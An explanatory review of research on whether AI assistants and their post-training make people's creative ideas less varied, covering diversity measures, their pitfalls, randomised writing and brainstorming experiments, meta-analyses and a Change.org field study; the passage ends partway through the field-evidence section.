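# Does assistant alignment shrink the collective diversity of human ideas?

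## What collective diversity is and how it is measured

Collective diversity is how much people's outputs differ from one another when they all work on the same task. It is a property of the whole set of outputs. It became a practical concern once millions of people began to write and brainstorm with the same few AI assistants, such as ChatGPT. Researchers call a fall in collective diversity homogenisation. An assistant can bring each user an individual gain (a story or a product idea that other people rate more highly) and still make the whole set of stories or ideas less varied.

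In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine looking outside at night and seeing the stars vanish one by one, and to suggest why. People working alone proposed that the world is an illusion whose artist is erasing the stars, that a huge cloud is moving across our view, or that aliens are draining the stars of energy. The language model Qwen3, answering by itself, proposed a sheet of dark matter drifting across the galaxy, then a living sheet of organisms resembling dark matter, then a living wave of dark matter. Each of the model's answers is decent, but they are nearly the same. Over eight such tasks (four on hypotheses, four on very short stories), paid raters scored the model's answers higher on average than those of people working alone. When people edited the model's draft, or the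 model finished theirs, quality generally rose too, and the answers were more varied than the model's own but less varied than those of people working alone.

### Three links between training and a population's ideas

"Assistant alignment" in the title means post-training, which is all the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant people like to use. Whether it shrinks collective diversity depends on three causal claims.

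The *training link* connects post-training to the model's output diversity, which is how much its answers to one prompt differ from one another when no user is involved. If this link holds, fifty answers from the assistant contain fewer distinct ideas than fifty from the same model before post-training. The *user link* connects the model's output to what people hand in, largely through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion one has been shown. The *population link* is about whether these small effects add up across everyone who does the task, which depends on the adoption rate, the share of those people who use the assistant for it.

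Any of these can fail while the others hold. A model might already be repetitive before post-training, in which case alignment didn't cause the repetition. Users might rewrite, ignore or react against what they see. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants read ideas from earlier participants before adding their own, and some also saw ideas from ChatGPT. Heavy exposure to the ChatGPT ideas raised the diversity of what people wrote. Without them, successive participants' ideas had become more alike. One explanation the paper offers is that merely seeing AI ideas prompts new ones, whereas actively writing with a model makes the results less diverse.

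The distinction also determines what a study can show. Sampling a model, even thousands of times, tests only the training link. An experiment that compares people with and without ChatGPT tests the user link, but it cannot show that post-training caused the result, because no participant used an untuned model.

### From base model to assistant

A base model has learned only to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. It continues the first line of a horror story as some author might have. It may follow a question with an answer, or with five more questions, as in an exam paper. Its output is both varied and unreliable because it has absorbed many people's ways of continuing a text.

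The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts with example answers and trains the model to imitate them. People wrote many of the early examples, but now other models often do. The open model family Olmo 3 is convenient for study because its developer publishes a copy of the model after each stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that its "Think" version learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions, all written by two other models. The developer then trained the "Instruct" version from that model, using about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources. The source of the examples matters for variety because a model trained on answers from only two models has only those models' habits to imitate.

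In preference tuning, people, or a model standing in for them, pick the better of two answers to a prompt, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a scoring model on these choices and then trains the assistant to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a scoring model. If most judges favour one kind of answer, the training pushes the assistant towards giving that kind nearly every time. Developers often add another round of post-training, using reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct rather than answers that judges prefer.

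### The measures

Most measures of diversity start from embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Embedding similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and, ideally, about 0 when the texts are unrelated. If $x_i$ is the vector of text $i$ out of $n$, scaled to length 1, then the cosine for texts $i$ and $j$ is $x_i \cdot x_j$.

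**Mean pairwise similarity** averages over all pairs of texts:

$$S = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} x_i \cdot x_j$$

Collective diversity is then $1 - S$. Other similarity scores can replace the cosine. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, compare each essay with the others on the same topic, once by overlap in wording and once by embeddings. If the score is 1 when two answers contain the same idea and 0 otherwise, $1 - S$ is the chance that two answers picked at random contain different ideas.

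**Similarity to the average of the others** compares each text with the middle of the crowd:

$$c_i = \cos\Big(x_i,\; \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} x_j\Big)$$

Doshi and Hauser (2024) used this measure in the story-writing experiment reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. It gives higher values than the pairwise mean because averaging cancels out what is peculiar to each text. In a large set where every pair has similarity $s$, each $c_i$ is about $\sqrt{s}$, so a pairwise similarity of 0.25 corresponds to a $c_i$ of about 0.5.

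**The share of unique key points** looks at content more directly. Padmakumar and He had a language model boil each essay down to a list of points, about seven per essay, then pooled the lists and grouped points with similar wording. The measure is

$$U = \frac{\text{number of groups}}{\text{number of points}}$$

and a low value means that many writers made the same arguments. The cut-off for "similar" does a lot of work. For essays that people wrote without any help, $U$ was 0.982 under a strict cut-off and 0.543 under a loose one. Only a comparison between groups at the same cut-off means anything.

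**The Vendi score** counts. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed the idea from ecology, where an "effective number of species" describes a forest better than a raw count when one species dominates. Put all the pairwise similarities in an $n \times n$ table $K$, with 1s on the diagonal, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. Roughly, each eigenvalue is the share of the set's content that lies along one independent direction, and the shares sum to 1. Then

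$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The score is 1 when all texts are identical and $n$ when no two have anything in common. A score of 5 means the set is as varied as five completely unrelated texts.

### A worked example

Suppose four people each write a story set at a lighthouse, first alone and then with the same assistant. The plots and similarities in this example are invented.

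| Writer | Alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A keeper falsifies the log to hide a wreck | A lonely keeper finds a letter from his dead wife |
| 2 | A developer plans a hotel in the tower and ends up living there | A lonely keeper finds his predecessor's diary |
| 3 | Migrating birds put the lamp on trial | A lonely keeper hears his lost brother on the radio |
| 4 | Two teenagers use the light to cheat in a boat race | A lonely keeper finds a note from her younger self |
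| Similarity of every pair | 0.2 | 0.8 |

All six pairs are equally similar, so the mean pairwise similarity is 0.2 without the assistant and 0.8 with it. When every pair has similarity $s$, the Vendi score is computed from one large eigenvalue, $(1+3s)/4$, and three small ones, $(1-s)/4$. Without the assistant, the eigenvalues are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the score is 3.79. With it, they are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and the score is 1.80, so the four writers' stories have slightly less variety than two unrelated stories.

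Mean pairwise similarity and the Vendi score do not always move together. Suppose two of four writers submit the same story, and the other two both submit a second, unrelated story. Two of the six pairs have similarity 1 and the rest 0, so the mean is 0.33 and the Vendi score is exactly 2. Four different stories with a similarity of 0.33 for every pair have the same mean but a Vendi score of 3.46. The mean therefore does not distinguish mild resemblance from duplication. It also changes little when variety is already high. Doubling the number of unrelated, equally common plots from 20 to 40 raises the chance of drawing two different ones only from 0.95 to 0.975, while the Vendi score doubles.

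Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures of diversity on series of datasets in which only one of three properties changed: variety (how many kinds of text there are), balance (how evenly the texts spread over the kinds) or disparity (how far apart the kinds lie). Mean pairwise distance was the most commonly used measure, but several others did better on all three. Small or null results therefore need care, though large gaps seem to hold whichever measure is used. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared ideas from people with ideas generated by or with GPT models in five datasets. The AI sets were less diverse in all 16 comparisons by pairwise similarity, and in all 32 by two other measures, similarity to the average and the mean link length in the shortest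 network that joins every idea.

### What the numbers can hide

An embedding similarity has no fixed meaning outside the model that produced it. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) ran six common embedding models on sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 (on a scale from 0 to 1) under one model and 0.189 under another. All six models ranked the pairs in roughly the same order, so a difference between two groups within one study can be sound, but raw scores from studies that used different models can't be meaningfully compared.

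Nor does a similarity mean much without a human baseline, because people repeat each other too. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, therefore divide the model's diversity by that of unaided people on the same task:

$$\rho = \frac{1 - S_{\text{model}}}{1 - S_{\text{human}}}$$

A ratio of 1 or more means that the model's answers are no more similar to one another than people's are. In the data of Terwiesch and colleagues, students' ideas for cheap new products had a mean similarity of 0.221, while GPT-4's ideas from a plain prompt had a mean similarity of 0.414. Subtracting each figure from 1 and dividing GPT-4's result by the students' gives a ratio of about 0.75.

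Text length is a less obvious source of error. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 long Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. Each comment's author and topic stayed the same, yet mean similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150 under DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare sentences. Liu had earlier reported that conservative users of one forum grew more alike after ChatGPT appeared, but that rise was 0.0081, an eighth of the increase that length alone produced. Replacing every comment with a random one of similar length still reproduced 81% of the reported gap between conservatives and liberals. Length had almost no effect on one embedding model built to compare sentences, but it did affect another.

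This problem threatens some kinds of study far more than others. Liu and Shu rated 31 studies of homogenisation for exposure to it. They judged six of the 12 studies that compared periods to be at risk, and none of the 14 that compared groups at one point in time using sentence-comparison models or commercial embedding services. They also re-measured Doshi and Hauser's stories and still found homogenisation with all three embedding models they tried. But the effect changed sign when they applied a popular correction, which subtracts the average vector and rescales what is left. They recommend comparing texts of similar length, running the scrambled-data test, and repeating the analysis with several embedding models.

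Shared topics also raise similarity. In the Reddit data, comments from unrelated threads became more alike in weeks of major political news and less alike again within six weeks. Experiments avoid most of this effect by giving everyone the same prompt, which studies of real platforms cannot do.

The hardest thing to separate is style from ideas. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) shows that a change of writing style alone, with the topic held constant, alters how far apart embeddings lie. A rise in similarity could therefore mean that people have the same thoughts, or only that they now phrase different thoughts in the same polished way. Researchers have tried to pull the two apart, and the answer changes with the task:

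- For product ideas the loss is mostly one of ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues had a language model rephrase all the ideas, human and AI alike, and 80 to 90% of the diversity gap remained.
- For essays, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, found nearly all of the gap in style. They compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models. Mean distance in meaning was 0.825 against 0.824; in style it was 0.348 against 0.089. The essays answered a range of prompts, however, so the distance between prompts may have swamped any narrowing within each one.
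- For comments on students' essays, surface variety concealed sameness. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) puts the similarity of six models' feedback 27 to 50% above that of human feedback, and 48 to 59% above it after masking superficial variation.

Measuring how varied the wording is cannot replace measuring how varied the ideas are. Karouzos and colleagues found that, on story prompts, an index of varied wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished Think model, while the mean distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in real use in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. After the petition site Change.org added an AI writing tool, petitions used a more varied vocabulary but also resembled one another more. The petitions also became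 about 50% longer, and Liu and Shu count the study among those exposed to the length problem.

Variety within a text also doesn't reliably indicate variety between texts. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2026), Hosanagar and Ahn had students write one story alone and another with ChatGPT, dividing the work in one of three ways. When the AI led and the student mainly approved its work, individual stories drew on a wider range of genres, but the set was the least diverse. An earlier version (2024) reports a mean similarity of 0.779 for those stories and 0.647 for the ones students wrote alone, and attributes the difference to the AI nudging different writers in similar directions.

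## Randomised experiments on writing and brainstorming with AI

In a single trial, Doshi and Hauser measured how an assistant affects both each writer and the whole set of stories. They recruited people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed stories from 293 of them. Each story had to be exactly eight sentences long, suit readers aged about 15 to 24, and be about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups: 95 had no help, 100 could request one story idea from GPT-4, and 98 could request up to five.

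Doshi and Hauser deliberately limited the help writers could get from GPT-4. Each click sent the model the same request, for a three-sentence summary of a story on the writer's topic. Writers couldn't reword the request, reply to the model or copy its text. In the group offered a single idea, 82 of 100 people took it, and in the group offered more than one, 93 of 98 took at least one. Doshi and Hauser kept people who didn't click in their assigned groups for the analysis, so differences between people who click and people who don't cannot explain the results.

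Another 600 people then read six stories each and rated their novelty and usefulness on nine-point scales, before learning that AI was involved in the experiment. The novelty ratings covered how novel, original and rare a story seemed, and the usefulness ratings covered how well it suited its readers and how likely it was to be developed into a publishable book.

| Change compared with writers without AI | One idea | Up to five ideas |
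|---|---|---|
| Novelty (scale 1 to 9) | +0.207 (5.4%) | +0.311 (8.1%) |
| Usefulness (scale 1 to 9) | +0.185 (3.7%) | +0.453 (9.0%) |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (scale 0 to 100) | +0.871 | +0.718 |
| Similarity to a GPT-4 idea (scale 0 to 100) | +4.29 | +4.11 |

The individual gain went mostly to writers who were less creative to begin with. Before the main task, everyone had listed ten words as unrelated to one another as possible, a quick test of creativity that a program can score. Among low scorers, access to five AI ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%, and readers found their stories up to 26.6% better written. High scorers gained almost nothing, so with five ideas the two groups ended up roughly level. Writers rated their own stories no higher with AI than without it.

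### How much more alike the stories became

The table's score for similarity to the group's other stories is the measure $c_i$ above, multiplied by 100. For its two rises people usually quote 10.7% and 8.9%, and it's easy to misread these figures as percentage rises in similarity. They are shares of a range. Among writers without AI, the most typical story scored 8.10 points higher than the least typical one, and 0.871 is 10.7% of 8.10. (The gain in novelty among low scorers also happens to be 10.7%, which doesn't help.)

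The actual percentage rise is much smaller. The embedding model that Doshi and Hauser used gives almost every pair of texts a high similarity score. Even an unaided story and a randomly chosen GPT-4 idea on the same topic scored 82.85 on average. If the unaided stories' similarity to one another was between 80 and 95, a rise of 0.871 is about 1%. But that percentage makes the rise look too small, because hardly any story could have scored in the lower part of the scale, whatever its author wrote. The range is also a poor basis for comparison, because it depends only on the highest- and lowest-scoring stories and tends to widen as more people take part.

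A better comparison for the rise is how much stories ordinarily differ in typicality. The p-value for the five-idea group (0.003) implies a standard deviation of roughly 1.7 points, so the two rises come to about 0.5 and 0.4 standard deviations. By that estimate, the average story from either AI group was more typical of its group than about two thirds of unaided stories were of theirs. This shift is moderate, and too small to notice by reading a handful of stories. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance, so the data don't show whether seeing more ideas increases or reduces convergence.

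Doshi and Hauser also tested for anchoring directly. They compared each assisted story with the first GPT-4 idea its writer had seen, and each unaided story with a random idea on the same topic. Assisted stories were 4.29 and 4.11 points closer to the idea than unaided stories were, and here the percentages (5.2% and 5.0%) are rises over the unaided mean. The test doesn't distinguish between writers sticking to the particular plot they saw and writers drifting towards GPT-4's kind of adventure story in general. Comparing each assisted story with an idea that another writer had seen would separate the two. Either would make the set of stories less varied if GPT-4's ideas are themselves alike.

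### The same ideas for different people

Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, asked each participant for as many ideas as possible, to test whether an assistant narrows each person's thinking or gives many people similar ideas. A trial that collects one story per person cannot distinguish the two. The researchers recruited 36 people and analysed data from 33. The tasks were to think of ways to make a stuffed toy more fun and a jigsaw puzzle more engaging, and to imagine the consequences of a fog that hides everything but people's feet and of gravity becoming very weak. Participants had eight minutes per task, and the instructions urged them to find ideas that no one else would think of.

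Everyone did two of the tasks with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by the musician Brian Eno and the painter Peter Schmidt with advice such as "Turn it upside down". The experiment had no unaided condition, so it compares only these two creative aids. Ideas produced with ChatGPT were closer to the average of everyone's ideas on the task, with a mean distance of 0.24, compared with 0.28 for the cards (p = 0.038). The difference is 0.47 standard deviations, close to what Doshi and Hauser's figures imply for stories.

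Within each person's own list, however, ideas were as varied with ChatGPT as with the cards (0.65 against 0.66). People also produced about one more idea per task with ChatGPT, and their lists covered 27% more categories. ChatGPT would therefore have seemed to each user to broaden their thinking. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people can notice and fix repetition in their own lists but can't see strangers' lists.

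Their sessions also suggest how the convergence happens. Of the 36 people recruited, 31 pasted the task straight into ChatGPT, so the model answered nearly the same question each time. Only one copied a whole answer without editing it. The rest picked, paraphrased and added ideas of their own, but the group's ideas still converged. Anderson and colleagues attribute this partly to how finished ChatGPT's answers look. A card that reads "Destroy the most important thing" has to be interpreted before it helps with a stuffed toy, and different people interpret it differently. The experiment is small, and the result depends on the measure. When the researchers sorted the ideas into categories by hand and counted those that only one person had reached, the difference (0.74 per person with ChatGPT, 0.97 with the cards) was not statistically significant.

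Brainstorming evidence from far more participants comes from a reanalysis of six experiments by Lee and Chung, which tested whether ChatGPT improves people's ideas for gifts, toys made from everyday objects and new uses for household items. Participants used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), a web search or neither, and each submitted one idea. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reran the original analysis and reproduced the main results. Raters judged ideas produced with ChatGPT more creative, by 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations.

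Lee and Chung assessed only how good each idea was. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) measured how much the same ideas differed from one another. Across five experiments, the ideas from people using ChatGPT were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons, according to *New in Nature*, a summary from the Mack Institute, the Wharton research institute where Meincke and Terwiesch work. The direction is consistent, but the 45 comparisons reuse the ideas from five experiments, so they are much weaker evidence than 45 separate trials would be.

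The most vivid example is a task that asked for a toy made from a brick and a fan. Of the ideas from people using ChatGPT, 94% overlapped with somebody else's, and nine people independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". None of the unaided people's ideas overlapped. The 94% needs some care, because the share of ideas with at least one match grows with the size of the group. If any two ideas have probability $p$ of sharing a concept and $n$ people take part, the expected share is roughly

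$$1 - (1-p)^{\,n-1}$$

If any two people have a $p = 0.05$ chance of sharing an idea, each person in a group of $n = 60$ has a 95% chance of overlapping with at least one other (both inputs are invented). So a modest chance of coincidence between any two people can produce 94% overlap, even if nearly everyone didn't have the same idea. The contrast with the unaided group, where nobody overlapped, is still hard to dismiss.

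Sharing a tool can make ideas converge even when the tool isn't a language model. *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* reanalysed an experiment in which people had listed uses for objects with or without Google. It simulated 10,000 groups of each size from 1 to 40 and counted the distinct uses each group produced. As group size increased, the groups without Google came to produce more distinct uses than those with it, in all 20 combinations of five coders and four objects. However, Axios (2025), in *Study: ChatGPT's creativity gap*, reported that people who searched the web produced the most unique concepts in Lee and Chung's data. Since search engines sometimes reduce the range of ideas, though not always, convergence among users isn't by itself evidence of an effect specific to assistants or to the way developers train them.

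### After the assistant is gone

If people only borrow ideas from the assistant, taking it away should restore the lost variety. For *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues brought 61 students into a laboratory on seven consecutive days. Each day the students spent up to three minutes listing uses for an object such as a pen or a brick, then worked without a time limit on a product problem, such as new functions for virtual-reality glasses. From day 2 to day 6, 31 students had ChatGPT (version 4.0) and the other 30 worked alone. Nobody had it on days 1 and 7. A follow-up on day 30 asked everyone to list uses for a sponge, again without help.

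On day 6, the ChatGPT group's lists scored 39.84 for novelty, against 14.80 for the other group's. (The score adds up the ratings of all of a student's ideas, so longer lists score higher.) Most of this advantage had gone by day 7, but a difference in similarity lasted longer. Before the ChatGPT group got access, mean similarity was about the same in both groups, at 0.35 for the ChatGPT group and 0.36 for the other. On day 30, more than three weeks after the ChatGPT group had last used it in the experiment, mean similarity was 0.39 in that group and 0.33 in the other.

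This result is intriguing but shaky, because the day-30 comparison rests on one object and about 30 people per group, so a few students with similar habits could produce much of the gap. The paper's subtitle also says "Creativity reverts", which is too simple a summary of the individual results. Liu and colleagues write that no advantage remained on day 30, yet one of their tables gives a significant difference in novelty (p = 0.038), and on day 7 the former ChatGPT users still had significantly more useful solutions to the product problem. If the convergence is real, the students may have picked up ChatGPT's way of searching for ideas, such as running through the same kinds of use in the same order, and kept it after they stopped using ChatGPT, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

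### An experiment in which AI ideas added variety

The largest trial in this section suggests the opposite. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze and colleagues collected 3,414 ideas from 844 volunteers in 48 countries, many of them readers of a newsletter for creative professionals. Participants had to think of a creative use for a tyre, a pair of trousers, a shoe, a table or a bottle. Before answering, they read a set of example ideas and ranked them by creativity. In the control condition, all six examples came from earlier participants. In the other conditions, a few or many came from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), with or without a label marking them as AI.

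Ashkinaze and colleagues ran the experiment in chains. Each new idea replaced the oldest example shown to the next people in the same condition, and a new chain started after 20 people. There were seven chains for every combination of object and condition, 175 in all. This design let them watch diversity change as ideas passed from person to person, which is impossible in a trial with isolated participants.

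When participants saw many AI examples, the whole pool of ideas was more diverse than in the control condition, whether the examples were labelled (Cliff's delta 0.31) or not (0.26). Cliff's delta is the chance that a value drawn from one condition exceeds a value drawn from the other, minus the chance of the reverse, so 0.31 means that the value from the AI condition is higher in about 65% of draws. A few AI examples had a small effect without the label (0.11) and no detectable effect with it. Individual creativity, scored by a language model trained on human ratings, did not differ between conditions. The AI examples therefore made ideas more varied but no better, which is almost the reverse of what Doshi and Hauser found.

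The way ideas changed along the chains explains much of this. In the control condition, the distance between ideas (multiplied by 100) fell by 0.39 points with each successive person, or about 7 points over a full chain, as people copied, adapted or stayed close to what the last few people had written. With many AI examples, the slope was higher by 0.53 or 0.57, making it very slightly positive. So most of the advantage came from preventing a decline. ChatGPT had not been shown the earlier ideas, so its examples did not build on them and interrupted the convergence.

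Put beside the other trials, the crucial difference is what the comparison group was doing.

| Trial | With AI | Comparison | Collective diversity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser | Could request GPT-4 story ideas | Worked alone | Lower |
| Anderson and colleagues | Chatted freely with GPT-3.5 | Drew cards with cryptic advice | Lower |
| Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch | Used GPT-3.5 | Searched the web or worked alone | Lower |
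| Liu and colleagues | Used ChatGPT 4.0 for five days | Worked alone | Lower |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Read GPT-3.5 ideas among other people's | Read only other people's ideas | Higher |

The two results are compatible. People who read one another's ideas can converge on them, and examples from outside the group can then add variety even if those examples would be narrow on their own. People who work alone have no group to converge with. An assistant may therefore reduce variety among novelists working separately but increase it in a meeting where everyone is elaborating on the first suggestion. Testing this would require an added condition in which participants saw no examples, since all five of Ashkinaze and colleagues' conditions showed them some.

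Other differences may also matter. The participants only read the AI ideas and never asked ChatGPT a question or worked its answer into a draft, which is the difference Ashkinaze and colleagues stress. The participants' answers were also much shorter than a story, with less room for a borrowed structure. The website also told people how unique each of their ideas was before giving them another object, which is an unusual encouragement to be different. Participants in every condition got this feedback, so it can't explain the gap between conditions, but it may have made them more willing to depart from the examples.

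Some evidence suggests that the effect depends on how people use AI. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a trial modelled on the *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest. Captions became less varied when AI helped generate ideas. When people wrote the captions and AI only helped choose among them, the captions were about as varied as those produced without AI.

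### Pooled estimates

Meta-analyses combine trials like these by putting all their results on a common scale. For most of them the scale is the standardised mean difference, Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{AI}} - M_{\text{no AI}}}{SD}$$

where the $M$s are the two groups' average scores and $SD$ is the standard deviation within groups. Hedges' $g$ is the same quantity with a small correction for small samples. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a $d$ can be turned into the chance that a random score from the AI group is higher than a random score from the other group. With $d = 0$ it is 50%.

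*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), the broader of the two meta-analyses of homogenisation, pooled 61 effects from 19 studies. Because effects from the same study aren't independent, the researchers used a three-level model, which estimates the variation within studies separately from the variation between them. They found a small homogenising effect, which a shorter conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts at $d = 0.334$. The effect holds up in sensitivity analyses, and publication bias (striking results being more likely to be published) doesn't explain it.

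A $d$ of 0.334 means that an assisted output is more typical of its group than an unaided one in about 59% of random pairings. The two distributions overlap by 87%, so no teacher or editor could reliably identify assisted work by its typicality. But the effect shifts the whole distribution slightly in one direction, so it can matter when very many people use the same assistant. $d$ does not measure how many ideas disappear, which depends on how much individual outputs vary in the first place and on whether diversity is measured by embedding distance or, as PsyPost reports of some of the pooled studies, by a human expert's rating of variety.

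De Rooij and Biskjaer also found stronger homogenisation in tasks that restrict what an answer can be about than in open-ended tests of divergent thinking. Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment used a very open-ended task, listing uses for a tyre. That fits the absence of homogenisation in their results, although it can't by itself explain an increase in diversity.

Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, found an effect on diversity that appears two and a half times as large, $g = -0.86$ (negative because they scored diversity, not similarity). However, this estimate is based on six effects from four studies with 1,017 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from -1.33 to -0.40. Excluding one outlier among the six effects reduces the estimate to -0.66.

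The selection of studies matters even more than their small number. Holzner and colleagues required separate groups of participants with and without AI, which excluded designs like that of Anderson and colleagues, where everyone tries both tools. They included Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, the one large trial with the opposite result, only in their comparison of ideas from people with ideas from models, so it is missing from the diversity estimate. According to their list, one of the four studies concerns short stories by people and by 60 language models. That study appears to compare people with machines, which would be expected to show a bigger gap than comparing assisted with unaided people. For all these reasons, the estimate of 0.334 deserves more weight, and -0.86 is better read as confirmation of the direction of the effect.

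Two meta-analyses of the individual gain give estimates that differ by a factor of two. Holzner and colleagues estimate it at $g = 0.27$ from 21 effects, with an interval (0.02 to 0.53) that barely excludes zero. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* estimates it at $g = 0.54$ from 141 effects in 44 studies, but also reports signs of publication bias, which would inflate the figure. In both, people without expertise gain more than experts, which is consistent with the larger gains among low scorers in Doshi and Hauser's trial.

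| Pooled estimate | Size | Chance that a random assisted output scores higher on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation, de Rooij and Biskjaer | 0.33 | 59% |
| Homogenisation, Holzner and colleagues | 0.86 | 73% |
| The same without the outlier | 0.66 | 68% |
| Individual gain, Holzner and colleagues | 0.27 | 58% |
| Individual gain, *Uneven Gains* | 0.54 | 65% |

The common scale doesn't show whether the gain or the loss is bigger. One row is in standard deviations of creativity ratings and another is in standard deviations of typicality, and there is no way to convert between them.

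### The models behind the results

Nearly all of this evidence comes from two generations of models that are now years old. Anderson and colleagues, Lee and Chung, and Ashkinaze and colleagues used GPT-3.5. Doshi and Hauser, and Liu and colleagues, used GPT-4. In Holzner and colleagues' collection, which extends to May 2025, GPT-4 accounts for 37 of 127 effects and GPT-3.5 for 25, and no other model accounts for more than about a tenth.

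All five trials used a finished assistant, so they test whether using one makes people's ideas less diverse, but not whether alignment training contributes to that effect. Only Padmakumar and He gave some writers an untuned model.

There is little evidence on whether newer assistants have the same effect on people. Axios reported that GPT-4's ideas were more diverse than GPT-3.5's but still less diverse than people's "by a lot", which suggests slow improvement at best over one generation. Holzner and colleagues found larger individual gains in studies with GPT-3.5 than in studies with GPT-4, but six of the 21 effects come from Lee and Chung, all with GPT-3.5, so the difference may reflect their tasks more than the model. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) criticises existing work for offering only snapshots of particular models and sets out to track creative output over three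 years of releases, but it studies models without users.

Two studies from 2026 combine human writing with later models. One is the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues with Qwen3, in which joint work was still less varied than that of people alone. In the other, *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays on car-free cities and the American electoral college, each under three different instructions. Another model then scored the structure of every essay. The essays became far more uniform in cohesion, with the variance of that score falling by 70 to 78%, but more varied in the number of perspectives they considered. Whether they became more or less varied in depth of argument depended on the instruction, and a specific request to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments made them more varied.

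These measure structure, and two essays with the same cohesion score can still make entirely different points. More importantly, no student took part in the rewriting in Inoshita and colleagues' study, whereas people in the trials with live users chose what to take from the assistant.

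## Evidence from real use: petitions, listings and published text

In experiments, people usually write once, for a small fee, on a topic the researcher chose. In ordinary life, they pick their own topics, decide whether to use an assistant, and often care what happens to the text. Field data can test whether people's writing also converges under these conditions. However, it is difficult to attribute any convergence to assistants, because ChatGPT reached much of the world at once in November 2022, leaving few groups of writers without it for comparison.

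### The late launch in Australia

In 2023 the petition site Change.org accidentally created a comparison group by releasing an AI writing tool in some countries before others. The tool, built on an OpenAI model, turns a short description of a cause into a full draft. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access from 2 October, but Australians did not get it until late December. As far as Corpus and colleagues could establish, internal logistics at the company caused the delay, so it was probably unrelated to what Australians were writing.

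Corpus and colleagues collected 1.5 million petitions and based their main analysis on 361,635 English-language ones from the four countries. They compared the 65 weeks before the tool with the 11 weeks when only Australia lacked it. They left out the 26 weeks in between, when Change.org was testing the tool on an unknown share of users.

Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from another. If $Y$ is an outcome such as the mean similarity of a week's petitions, the estimated effect of the tool is

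$$(Y_{\text{tool, after}} - Y_{\text{tool, before}}) - (Y_{\text{Australia, after}} - Y_{\text{Australia, before}})$$

Suppose similarity rose from 0.240 to 0.310 in the countries with the tool and from 0.250 to 0.264 in Australia (invented figures). The tool's estimated effect is 0.070 − 0.014 = 0.056. Subtracting the Australian change removes whatever affected all four countries equally, such as the spread of ChatGPT. Using changes instead of levels removes lasting differences between the countries. The estimate is correct provided that, without the tool, similarity would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

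The median petition grew from 110 words to 201, but the subtraction leaves only about 54 of the 91 extra words attributable to the tool. Petitions had been getting longer anyway, presumably in part because people were already drafting them in ChatGPT.

The estimated effect on mean pairwise similarity, $S$, is a rise of 0.056 (95% confidence interval 0.049 to 0.063) from an average of 0.240, or 23%. The percentage looks large partly because the starting average is low. The same rise lowers collective diversity, $1 - S$, from 0.760 to 0.704, or about 7%.

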